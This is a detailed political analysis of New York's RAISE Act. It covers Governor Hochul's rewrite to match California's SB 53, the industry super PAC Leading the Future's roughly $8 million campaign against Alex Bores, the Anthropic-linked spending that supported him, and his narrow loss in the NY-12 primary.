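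The second reason, a wish to match SB 53, fits Hochul's proposal better. Vagueness could explain why she removed the ban on "unreasonable" risk, but the $10 million fine and the $5 million threshold for distilled models were specific. Matching SB 53 explains all three deletions, because the proposal adopted California's terms as a package. Doing so was also politically convenient, because Hochul could sign an AI safety law without asking the largest developers to do much more than California already required.

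But uniformity was also the lobbyists' argument. If Hochul adopted it because Samuels or an AI company convinced her, then the industry did influence the rewrite, through persuasion rather than money or threats. Her staff could also have reached the same conclusion by reading SB 53 after Governor Newsom signed it in September, and the proposal would have looked the same.

Hochul's later conduct gives the California explanation some further support. In September 2026, she suggested that New York might need an AI "kill switch," a way to turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a "significant about-face" but noted that the idea followed California's lead. According to Spangler, Newsom had recently proposed kill switches. Hochul thus moved toward California's position both when it meant weakening New York's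 bill and when it meant considering stricter rules.

Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, and circumstances had changed by then. Spangler reported that executives of major AI companies had called for a slowdown in development. Hochul had also imposed a one-year moratorium on building large data centers that July. Her tougher position in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what she feared in 2025. She also did not sign every AI bill. *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard and Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 she approved a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots after vetoing another AI measure.

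### Did she go further than Tech:NYC wanted?

According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's proposal ignored Tech:NYC's preference for some of the RAISE Act's wording. This counts against the theory that she simply gave her fundraisers what they wanted, since a donor's trade group dictating the changes would presumably have kept the wording it liked.

The claim also appears to conflict with Tech:NYC's public position. Dayen reported that a representative of the group had told The New York Times it wanted the bill to resemble California's law more closely. Samuels publicly defended making the bill more like California's. The accounts can be reconciled, since a group might want the two laws broadly aligned and still prefer New York's wording on a few points. But Lapowsky's sources were unnamed critics of the rewrite, and they did not specify which wording the group preferred. Their claim also made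 Hochul look more extreme than the industry, which suited their side of the negotiation.

If the claim is true, Hochul may have wanted the two laws to be identical, which would have meant changing even wording that Tech:NYC liked. She may instead have been more concerned about opponents outside New York, such as Andreessen Horowitz, who had wanted a veto. Or she may have started with an extreme offer so that she could make concessions later, as she did. Only the second of these motives would mean that she was yielding to pressure, and nothing on record shows that she negotiated with those firms.

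### Trump's executive order

Hochul sent out her rewrite two days before President Trump signed the December 11 order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. She knew the order was coming because Trump had said that week he would sign an order creating "One Rulebook" for AI, Lapowsky reported.

That gave Hochul a possible defensive motive. A law much stricter than any other state's would have been an obvious first target, while a copy of SB 53 would have put New York in the same position as California. Lapowsky also noted that some people had suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard, so a law modeled on it might have had a better chance of surviving federal action. A White House official later told Spangler that the "most restrictive States" should not dictate national policy, which suggests that having a stricter law than other states was risky.

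But Hochul didn't mention a lawsuit in either of the reasons she gave, and her behavior after the order suggests that fear of one didn't drive her decision. She agreed to stricter terms in the week after Trump signed the order and then signed the bill, which Berman and Oberfield described as an apparent act of defiance. In her statement about a "unified benchmark", she also criticized the federal government for failing to protect the public. The order may have made California's text more attractive to her, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

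Even if the order influenced Hochul, that explanation would not be completely separate from industry pressure, because large AI companies had lobbied the White House to block state rules. If that lobbying helped bring about the order, the industry could have affected her decision indirectly. Showing this would require evidence about Trump's motives as well as hers.

### The records that could settle the question

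The industry's arguments for uniformity probably contributed to the rewrite, since Hochul adopted both the argument and the accompanying text. There is little evidence that donations or fear of Leading the Future changed her decision. Showing more would require internal records, and dated drafts of her proposal would be the most useful. If her staff had settled on SB 53 in early October, just after Newsom signed it, then neither the December ad nor Trump's order could have been the original cause. If they had planned to keep most of the June 2025 text until the San Francisco trip, the case for donor influence would be much stronger.

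Hochul's calendar and her office's correspondence with lobbyists would also help, but she has kept her calendar private. As of January 2026, Bragg reported, the latest meeting schedules her office had published were for September 2024. Her office had refused to release the fuller calendar she uses, arguing partly that it was "subject to change," although it had released redacted calendars for other officials. The published schedules are also vague, and the one for September 2024 lists 48 "private events" without identifying which were fundraisers.

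Fundraising records have similar gaps. Hochul declined to join the state's public matching program, which would have required her campaign to report the date, hosts and contributions for each fundraiser to a regulator (Bragg and Garber, 2026, *Hochul Avoids Campaign Matching Funds — and a Fundraiser Disclosure Rule*). Her campaign said she wanted to save taxpayers' money. Donors can also get around the limits on gifts to a candidate by giving to party accounts, according to *Donor strategies in New York governor election* (Roy, 2026), so a search of her campaign's filings could miss money meant to help her.

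## Why did a super PAC choose Alex Bores first, and what did its ads say?

Leading the Future targeted Bores first because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, which its leaders considered a clear example of the state laws they wanted to stop. Its first ad against him, in December 2025, attacked the act. Most of the later ads were about his donors and his former employer, Palantir. The harshest accused him of building and selling technology for deportations, a charge that went well beyond the evidence.

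### The money and the people behind Leading the Future

AI investors and executives launched the super PAC Leading the Future in late August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The launch announcement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), lists the main supporters: Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group planned to support candidates who favored rapid AI development and oppose those who did not. According to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025), it also wanted to counter "doomer" voices (a dismissive label for people who fear an AI catastrophe), though it said it backed "sensible guardrails."

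The super PAC began operating in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, California's was about to pass SB 53, and Illinois later enacted its own frontier AI law.

Leading the Future passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on policy and does not have to disclose its donors.

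About half of the promised $100 million had arrived by the end of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the total at $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Each man later doubled his contribution to $25 million, and the Brockmans gave $25 million as a couple, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The four donors therefore gave $75 million in total.

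Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Federal election filings cannot confirm the whole sum if some of it went to the nonprofit.

The group's two leaders come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Having a leader from each party helped the group work in both parties' primaries, but it reportedly frustrated the Trump White House, which also disliked strict AI rules.

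Vlasto is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost. Leading the Future hoped to match that record, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

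Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that the launch was the founders' response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. This may be true nationally, but it explains little about New York, where Anthropic had not backed the RAISE Act before the legislature passed it.

### OpenAI and the Brockmans' donations

Greg Brockman's role caused trouble inside OpenAI. At a meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, according to Inc. (2026).

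On June 1, three weeks before the primary, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations." It also criticized "astroturfing" by AI advocacy groups. Some OpenAI employees were relieved. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC.

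Transformer found the statement incomplete. Lehane was one of the people who advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles also believed that he had picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a May 3 text message that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them." He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say."

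OpenAI and Leading the Future both replied that the company had never funded any part of the network. Federal filings support this for the super PAC, naming the Brockmans as donors. By "OpenAI," Leamer may have meant Greg Brockman, whose money could have reached the nonprofit through Leading the Future. There is no public list of the nonprofit's donors to settle the matter.

There is no evidence that OpenAI helped choose Bores as a target. The company said Lehane was not currently involved with Leading the Future. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said Moffatt and Vlasto made every decision about candidates themselves, although he had an obvious interest in saying so.

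### The stated reasons for choosing Bores

Moffatt and Vlasto named Bores as their first target on November 17, 2025, while the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), they called the bill typical of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" and warned that such laws would hold the country back. They wanted a single national framework instead. Transformer reported that the super PAC and Build American AI also ran a $10 million campaign that year for a federal law to override state AI laws.

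Their second argument was that such laws would "open the door for China" to win the race for AI leadership. The passages CNBC quoted do not identify a clause in the bill that would do this. The most likely candidate is the ban on unreasonably risky releases, since it could have kept a finished model off the market. But the ban concerned only extreme risks, and it applied to both Chinese and American developers that met the bill's thresholds. The bill's other duties would have taken up staff time but were unlikely to decide a race between companies that spend billions on computing.

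Vlasto gave a third reason in January 2026, saying that Bores had pushed legislation to "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats" and to appease his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters." Bores did have supporters who worried about AI catastrophe. But he circulated the first draft of the bill in August 2024, more than a year before he began raising money for Congress, so his congressional donors cannot be the reason he wrote it.

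The remark about bureaucrats fits the amended law, with its new AI office, better than the bill that first provoked the group.

Sponsoring the RAISE Act does not by itself explain why the super PAC chose Bores, because Micah Lasher, the rival who eventually beat him, had co-sponsored it. The industry had another apparent reason to oppose Lasher, who supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

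Bores differed from Lasher in ways that probably mattered. He was the bill's lead sponsor in the Assembly, and according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, he centered his campaign on AI more aggressively than other candidates did that year. Leading the Future wanted Congress to write a national framework, so it had good reason to keep out a member who understood the technology and would push for strict rules. That would also explain why the group kept opposing him after Hochul had weakened the bill.

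Transformer reported that by around June 2026, Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, despite having spent millions of dollars against its sponsor. The endorsement may have been consistent with the group's earlier position, because Hochul's rewrite had brought the law much closer to what the industry wanted. But it removed the main reason Moffatt and Vlasto had given for targeting Bores. The remaining reasons were his likely votes in Congress and, according to their critics, the wish to make an example of him.

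### How Bores responded

In an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) describes a call about the super PAC's plans that took place on November 16, the day before the announcement. By his account, the group first pledged to spend "millions" against him and later at least $10 million.

Bores's first public statement emphasized his master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade in the technology industry. He said that if the super PAC feared people who understood its business, "they are telling on themselves." In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he described this background as the "exact profile" the group wanted to go after. This was a good answer to the charge that the bill was "uninformed," but it did not address the patchwork argument.

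Bores also used the attack to raise money. Later that Monday, he asked his followers on X to contribute if they did not want "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy." The same month, he joked to WIRED that he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation. His campaign regarded the attention as a net benefit.

### The ads and what they cost

Think Big paid for the ads. The sums below come from press reports based mainly on federal filings, which outside groups must update as they spend.

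| Date | Subject | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The RAISE Act, with images of Sam Bankman-Fried | Nearly $120,000 |
| January 2026 | Palantir's work for immigration enforcement | $326,000 at first report |
| February 2026 | Donations from people at Palantir | $1.1 million in total by February 19 |
| March to June 2026 | A mailer about Bankman-Fried's donor network, plus more television, mail and text messages | About $8 million in total |

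Leading the Future released the December ad together with one for a Texas race. It told CNN that the two ads were the "opening phase" of its midterm effort and part of a seven-figure campaign. The New York ad criticized the RAISE Act and showed Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and is in prison for fraud. Before his arrest, he gave heavily to causes linked to effective altruism, including work on AI risk.

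That history does not connect Bankman-Fried to the bill; he was already in jail when Bores sent developers the first draft. The image encouraged viewers to distrust a safety law because a convicted fraudster had once funded work on the same subject.

The January ad switched from the RAISE Act to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a subject that mattered more to Manhattan Democrats. Wright reports in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* that the narrator begins, "He's running from his past, while ICE is in our communities." Bores's LinkedIn page flashes on the screen, and the narrator adds that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Think Big's first reported payment for this ad was nearly three times what it had spent on the December one.

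In February, Think Big turned to donations Bores had accepted from people at Palantir. Its basic claim was true. Current and former Palantir employees had donated to both of his Assembly campaigns and to his congressional campaign. The amounts were small, at least at the start of the congressional race. By Bores's own count, Palantir employees gave $15,200 of the $1.2 million he raised on his first day, or a little over 1%. He had not counted former employees, who were harder to identify.

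In the mailer, Think Big said that Bores had received more than $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network, a figure that state election filings confirm, according to TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores*. Grigera Naón (2026), writing on March 20, connects the charge to Bankman-Fried's donor network of 2022, the year Bores first ran for the Assembly. FTX did not collapse until that November, so most of the politicians who took money from the network that year had no reason to suspect fraud. Think Big also claimed that "Bankman-Fried's buddies" were now bankrolling Bores. That claim was much less precise, because it extended Bankman-Fried's disgrace to people who shared some of his concerns about AI.

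The attack was also awkward for Think Big, which had cryptocurrency donors of its own and shared a strategist with the industry's super PAC.

Think Big did roughly six-sevenths of its spending in the four months before the primary. It had reported about $446,000 for its first two ads by the end of January. Its total reached $1.1 million by February 19, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). On primary day, The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat* put the total at more than $7 million, while NOTUS and Fortune put it at about $8 million.

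Leading the Future gave Think Big enough money for this increase, transferring $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and another $10 million in the second, according to Axios and its later report, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Think Big did not spend all of that against Bores, and the final total fell short of the $10 million he says the group had promised.

The campaign against Bores still took an unusually large share of the network's budget. Transformer reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent a little more than $18 million on campaign ads by about the time of the primary. About two-fifths of that went toward trying to defeat Bores, a single Assembly member. In other races, the network mostly promoted candidates. CNBC counted 28 candidates it had backed and mentioned only Bores as someone it had opposed.

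### What Bores did at Palantir

Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). He joined as a data scientist, and by the time he left he was one of a few people leading its federal government work. Palantir had a contract with ICE throughout this period. Bores says he never worked on that contract and that his projects were for other agencies, including the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs. His campaign adds that he turned down a government request to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract.

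In the January ad, Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations." City & State found no evidence that Bores himself had built or sold anything for the agency. Think Big could fairly have said that he drew a salary in a senior job at a company that earned money from ICE, and that he stayed for about two years after the contract became a public controversy.

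The claim that Bores's technology powered ICE might have been true without his knowledge, if the agency used software he had developed for someone else. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system. His campaign said Palantir used the system to read banks' loan records for the Justice Department, but not for ICE. Outsiders cannot easily check the campaign's account, because it depends on which code Palantir reused. Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company that the ads misrepresented his record, according to Briefly's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*.

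Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the statements "false and defamatory." It also sent letters to the television stations. Broadcasters may not censor a candidate's own ads, but they can refuse an outside group's, so the stations could have taken the ad down without Think Big's consent. The campaign complained that Think Big had bought the airtime so late on a Friday that stations could not pull the ad over the weekend. When City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) covered the dispute the following Monday, it was unclear whether any station would pull the ad.

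Vlasto answered the letter by accusing Bores of hypocrisy. He demanded that Bores disclose how long he had worked at Palantir, how much he had earned, what he had worked on, and whether ICE had used any of it. The last demand undercuts Think Big's ad, which had already told voters as a fact that ICE ran on Bores's technology.

Bores's supporters in turn accused Leading the Future of hypocrisy, because Joe Lonsdale, one of its original backers, co-founded Palantir and supports Trump. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. If so, Lonsdale's money did not pay for the ads, but he still helped fund a network that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir.

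Bores's account of why he left Palantir has weaknesses too. In 2022, he said he had quit when the company decided to renew its ICE contract without the safeguards he was recommending, but the renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had expected the renewal and made plans to leave once it became clear that Palantir would let ICE's deportation branch use its software. But The Intercept had reported in 2017 that this branch already had access. Bores left only after lining up another job, and he gave City & State few details of his internal objections beyond mentioning conversations with colleagues. Cass said, however, that he had given up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

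In mid-February, Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) reported that Bores, who said he had quit Palantir on moral grounds, had faced a claim about sexual comments at the company. The claim is not a finding, and it has no bearing on whether he worked on the ICE contract. He may still have left because of ICE, since people often have several reasons to change jobs. But the claim makes his departure harder to present as a simple act of conscience, which mattered because he had made that story a key part of his campaign.

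### Why most of the ads left out AI

Vlasto defended the Palantir ad by saying that Bores "now postures for political gain" and that, given this rhetoric, "the public is entitled to full transparency." That is a reason to raise the subject, but it doesn't explain why a group that exists to influence AI policy would spend its money on a candidate's connection to deportations.

Hunt, the group's spokesman, came closer to an explanation when he said that the debate over AI was still in its infancy and would develop over future elections (Political Bytes, 2026). In other words, few people were yet choosing a candidate because of AI. The group's ads supporting Democrats in Illinois also left out the candidates' views on AI and praised them for achievements such as voting for the Affordable Care Act.

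ICE was a much stronger subject in this district. City & State expected the primary to depend largely on how the candidates would fight Trump's agenda, and federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, where Lasher traveled to join the protests. Most of the Democrats in the race, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE. Bores was also open to criticism from the left, and the president of Arc of Justice, a civil rights nonprofit, had attacked his Palantir career that month. In a neighboring district, an unrelated super PAC was using Palantir against Brad Lander, a former city comptroller, because the city had invested in the company.

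The RAISE Act would have been a poor subject for a long campaign against Bores. The bill polled well, and few Manhattan Democrats were likely to turn against a candidate for regulating large AI companies. Every ad about the law would have publicized the accomplishment Bores most wanted voters to remember. After Leading the Future endorsed the law, it could hardly have kept attacking him for passing it.

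## Who paid to support Bores, and how much was spent in all?

Groups focused on AI spent about $19 million to help Bores, more than twice the roughly $8 million that Think Big spent against him. About two-thirds of the $19 million came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, whose parent organization had received $20 million from Anthropic. Most of the rest came from a cryptocurrency billionaire's super PAC and two smaller groups, one backed by labor unions.

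### Jobs and Democracy PAC

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to promote AI safety rules. The nonprofit can take part in politics without naming its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists three super PACs tied to it: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First for both parties. *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Carson's side set up its super PAC explicitly to counter Leading the Future.

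Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $13.1 million supporting Bores. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page that tracks the network's money, rounds the figure to $13.2 million. That was about four-fifths of the PAC's spending on candidates.

Jobs and Democracy PAC put $450,000 into the race in February, about two months after Think Big's first ad, Bloomberg Government reported. By June 5 it had spent only $3.9 million for Bores, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). It therefore spent more than $9 million in the last two and a half weeks before the primary.

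A super PAC must name its donors, but that reveals little when the donor is a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that $15.4 million came from Public First Action and about $4 million from Public First, so about 94% of the PAC's money came from within its own network.

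Public First's donors are public, and many of them work at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave the super PAC $1 million in May that it was free to spend on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Citation Needed lists five other Anthropic employees who gave to the network's super PACs, bringing the total from the company's staff to nearly $3.2 million. Four of the five gave between $250,000 and $1 million each from June 8 to June 11, about two weeks before the primary.

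Public First took in $3.4 million from April to June and spent nearly all of it, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Much of the Anthropic employees' money probably went toward electing Bores, given those dates and Public First's transfers to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

### Anthropic's $20 million

Anthropic (2026) announced its gift to Public First Action on February 12. The company said it wanted more transparency from developers, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed any federal law that would override state AI laws without replacing them with stronger safeguards. This put the company in direct conflict with Leading the Future over laws like the RAISE Act.

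Anthropic's February announcement of its first $20 million donation set no limit on using the money in elections. The press took it as election money, and Bloomberg Government ran the story under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic has since said that the donation could not be used for federal election activity. On July 21, when it announced a second $20 million donation, it described a broader restriction, saying that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The second donation came four weeks after the primary, so it could not have helped Bores even without the restriction.

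If Public First Action kept to the restriction, Anthropic's corporate money did not pay for any ads for Bores. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because the nonprofit does not publish its donors or show how it spent each donation. But it had enough money from other sources to comply. Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, and a source told Axios that Anthropic had given only its original $20 million. Other donors had therefore given at least $40 million before those ten days, well over twice what the nonprofit passed to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

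Little is known about those other donors. Carson told Brown and colleagues that nongovernmental organizations had contributed $30 million before Anthropic gave anything, but he did not name them.

The restriction also matters less than it might seem, because a nonprofit that runs both education and election campaigns can spend restricted money on education and save its unrestricted money for elections. Anthropic's gift could have helped Bores in this way without breaking any condition. Still, Fortune's headline on the article by Brown and colleagues was wrong to say that Anthropic "spent $10 million to rescue him."

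### Larsen, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance

Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic, paid for a super PAC called You Can Push Back. Its report to the FEC for May lists $3.51 million from Larsen and $1,500 from all other donors. By the end of that month the PAC had spent $1.9 million on independent expenditures and another $1 million on operating costs, including $350,000 for a consultant on its field program.

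On June 5, You Can Push Back (2026) then reported spending $778,768 on television ads. It had ended May with less than $580,000 in the bank, so it must have raised more money or bought some of the airtime on credit.

Larsen told Brown and colleagues that the decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. But the threats on record came from Leading the Future, not OpenAI.

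Dream NYC, a smaller group registered with a Washington address, had spent $581,549 supporting Bores by early June, according to Transformer. Politico found only one disclosed donor, an Anthropic employee who had given $50,000.

Guardrails Alliance had the weakest ties to AI companies. It registered in May, and its backers included the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party, a left-wing party influential in New York (Wimbish, 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*). Current and former tech workers also contributed. The group had raised $5 million, but its first purchase, two video ads in the last week of the race, cost only $250,000. In one ad, the group said that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were trying to buy the seat.

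That was true of Think Big's donors, but by then groups supporting Bores were spending more than Think Big was.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports after the primary gave totals from about $20 million to more than $27 million. The totals differ mostly because they count different spenders. The first two rows of this table are based on FEC filings, and the third is from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising.

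| Total | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | The two main networks: about $13.1 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores and $8.15 million from Think Big against him | Larsen's PAC, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance |
| $27.4 million | All AI-related groups: $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him | The candidates' own spending, other outside groups, and PACs' operating costs |
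| About $26 million | Advertising by everyone, including the candidates and groups that supported Lasher | Costs other than advertising, such as canvassing and consultants |

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) reports the $21.3 million figure, which The Intercept calculated. AInauten's *The $27 million Al proxy war over Alex Bores* breaks down the $27.4 million. The difference, about $6.1 million, came from the smaller groups on Bores's side. Their spending itemized above comes to roughly $3.5 million, so they or similar groups must have spent the remaining $2.6 million, probably in the last days of the race.

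AdImpact's total is lower than the $27.4 million, even though it covers more spenders, because it counts only advertising. Independent expenditures can also pay for mail, text messages and door-knocking. By AdImpact's measure, this was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

On December 1, Transformer's tracker showed $15.03 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores, almost $2 million more than the other counts. Late or corrected filings may explain some of the gap. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) shows that the FEC had asked the PAC in July to clarify its report for April 1 to June 3. With the higher figure, the total for Bores would be about $21 million.

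Leading the Future used that same number on primary day, telling The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had spent "$21 million across 5 dark-money super PACs." The sum is therefore plausible, but the description is only partly right. Jobs and Democracy PAC fits the "dark money" label because it got most of its funds from a nonprofit with secret donors, but You Can Push Back named Larsen in its filings. The teachers' unions can only loosely be called allies of Anthropic.

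Rogelberg (2026) makes a similar mistake in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, writing that the two AI companies had spent the money themselves. No filing shows either company paying for an ad in the race.

AI-linked groups spent more to support Bores than to oppose him. It is less certain that people with a personal stake in AI companies gave more to his side. About $6.7 million on his side can be traced through filings to Larsen and Anthropic's employees, though some of it went to other candidates. Think Big spent more than that, but Public First Action's unnamed donors could easily have given enough to make up the difference.

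### Was Bores bought?

Leading the Future argued that Bores was the only candidate in the race who was bought and paid for. Vlasto told Brown and colleagues that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups" it funds had spent millions to send Bores to Congress. He said the super PAC had predicted this "from day one."

At a debate on June 4, Bores's rival Lasher said Bores was telling voters "half the story" by talking about one AI company's attacks but not Anthropic's support, Fortune (2026) reported. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy who was also running, told Bores he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" and was not really standing up to Trump's donors.

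Bores replied that the race was "one ideology versus another" and that his supporters, from teachers to tech workers, had united after AI donors pledged $10 million to stop him. Carson also described two philosophical movements, both with wealthy backers. He said Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would win either way. Those comments make it hard to believe that Anthropic needed Bores in particular, but also harder to explain why Carson's network spent $13 million on the race.

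The order of events supports Bores. Leading the Future was already advertising against him when Anthropic announced its gift in February, and Jobs and Democracy PAC reported its first spending a week later. Leading the Future was therefore wrong about this race when it told The New Republic that Anthropic's side had started the spending war. Vlasto's prediction came true at least partly because Leading the Future's own attacks brought in donors like Larsen.

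The need to counter the campaign against Bores explains why his supporters started spending, but it is a weaker explanation for how much they eventually spent. In early June, Transformer's tracker showed $5.5 million spent for Bores and $4.2 million against him. By the primary, spending against him had grown by $4 million and spending for him by almost $14 million. Donors who only wanted to match the spending against him could have stopped much sooner.

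There is also no sign that the money changed Bores's position on AI. He wrote the RAISE Act long before these groups existed, and one of Anthropic's co-founders had publicly criticized it. It is fairer to worry that a member of Congress who won with this much help would have reason to listen to the people who provided it. Citation Needed notes that some critics also believe the rules Anthropic favors would benefit its business. Anthropic answers that such rules would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself and should spare smaller developers.

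### Direct donations

Donations to Bores's own campaign, which federal law caps, also came largely from outside the district. City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026) found that almost half of the $2.2 million he had reported by February came from California. The city of Berkeley alone had given slightly more than all of Manhattan. Lasher had raised 68% of his money in Manhattan and Schlossberg 41%.

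City & State traced the pattern to Bores's years in technology and to West Coast networks such as effective altruism. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he was raising money from "ordinary Americans wherever he can get it." Donors in Berkeley are probably not typical of the country, but Bores had also raised more than $260,000 within the district, about as much as his leading rivals. The local share looks small mainly because he had raised so much elsewhere.

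Anthropic's employees had given Bores's campaign $186,000 by early June, more than the staff of any other AI company that Transformer tracked. Google's employees had given $73,800 and OpenAI's $57,500.

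## Did the attacks cost Bores the election?

The attacks may have caused Bores's defeat, since he lost by only 4,303 votes, but there is no good evidence that they did. They also brought him attention and about $19 million in outside help, and Lasher had strong advantages unrelated to AI.

### The result and the candidates' positions on AI

In the certified count, Lasher won 41,940 votes (38.9%) and Bores 37,637 (34.9%). Jack Schlossberg came third with 11,719 (10.9%), followed by Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher, with 7,819 (7.2%) and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer, with 6,588 (6.1%). Three other candidates together won less than 2%. Lasher's final margin of 4,303 votes was almost the same as his lead shortly before midnight on election night, which was 4,284 (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026, *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*).

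The two leading candidates, Bores and Lasher, largely agreed about AI. Bores promised to pursue in Congress the kind of regulation he had sponsored in Albany. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centers, which the act did not address. Schlossberg called Bores's proposed rules "a dream come true" for tech companies because, he said, they would leave the companies with too much control (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*). Conway ran almost entirely on removing President Trump from office.

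Almost three-quarters of voters therefore chose one of the RAISE Act's sponsors. Few may have had the bill in mind, but the result does not suggest that sponsoring it hurt a candidate.

### The case that the attacks backfired

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with lifting Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Encode had supported the RAISE Act, so Calvin had reason to prefer this explanation, but reporters had reached a similar view before the vote. Izaguirre wrote in early June that the spending seemed to have elevated Bores's campaign. The Verge's *AI tried to bury this politician* described Bores as a once-obscure assemblyman and invoked the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention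 to it.

In *The Race at the Center of Everything*, Lange, a New York political analyst who grew up in the district, explains why the attention might have won Bores votes. Lange thought Bores would probably lose an ordinary contest between neighborhoods. To win, he needed an issue that mattered across the district and that he knew better than his opponents. The super PACs' ads made AI more prominent and put Bores at the center of the discussion, and he used that attention to get prime-time cable appearances and raise substantial funds.

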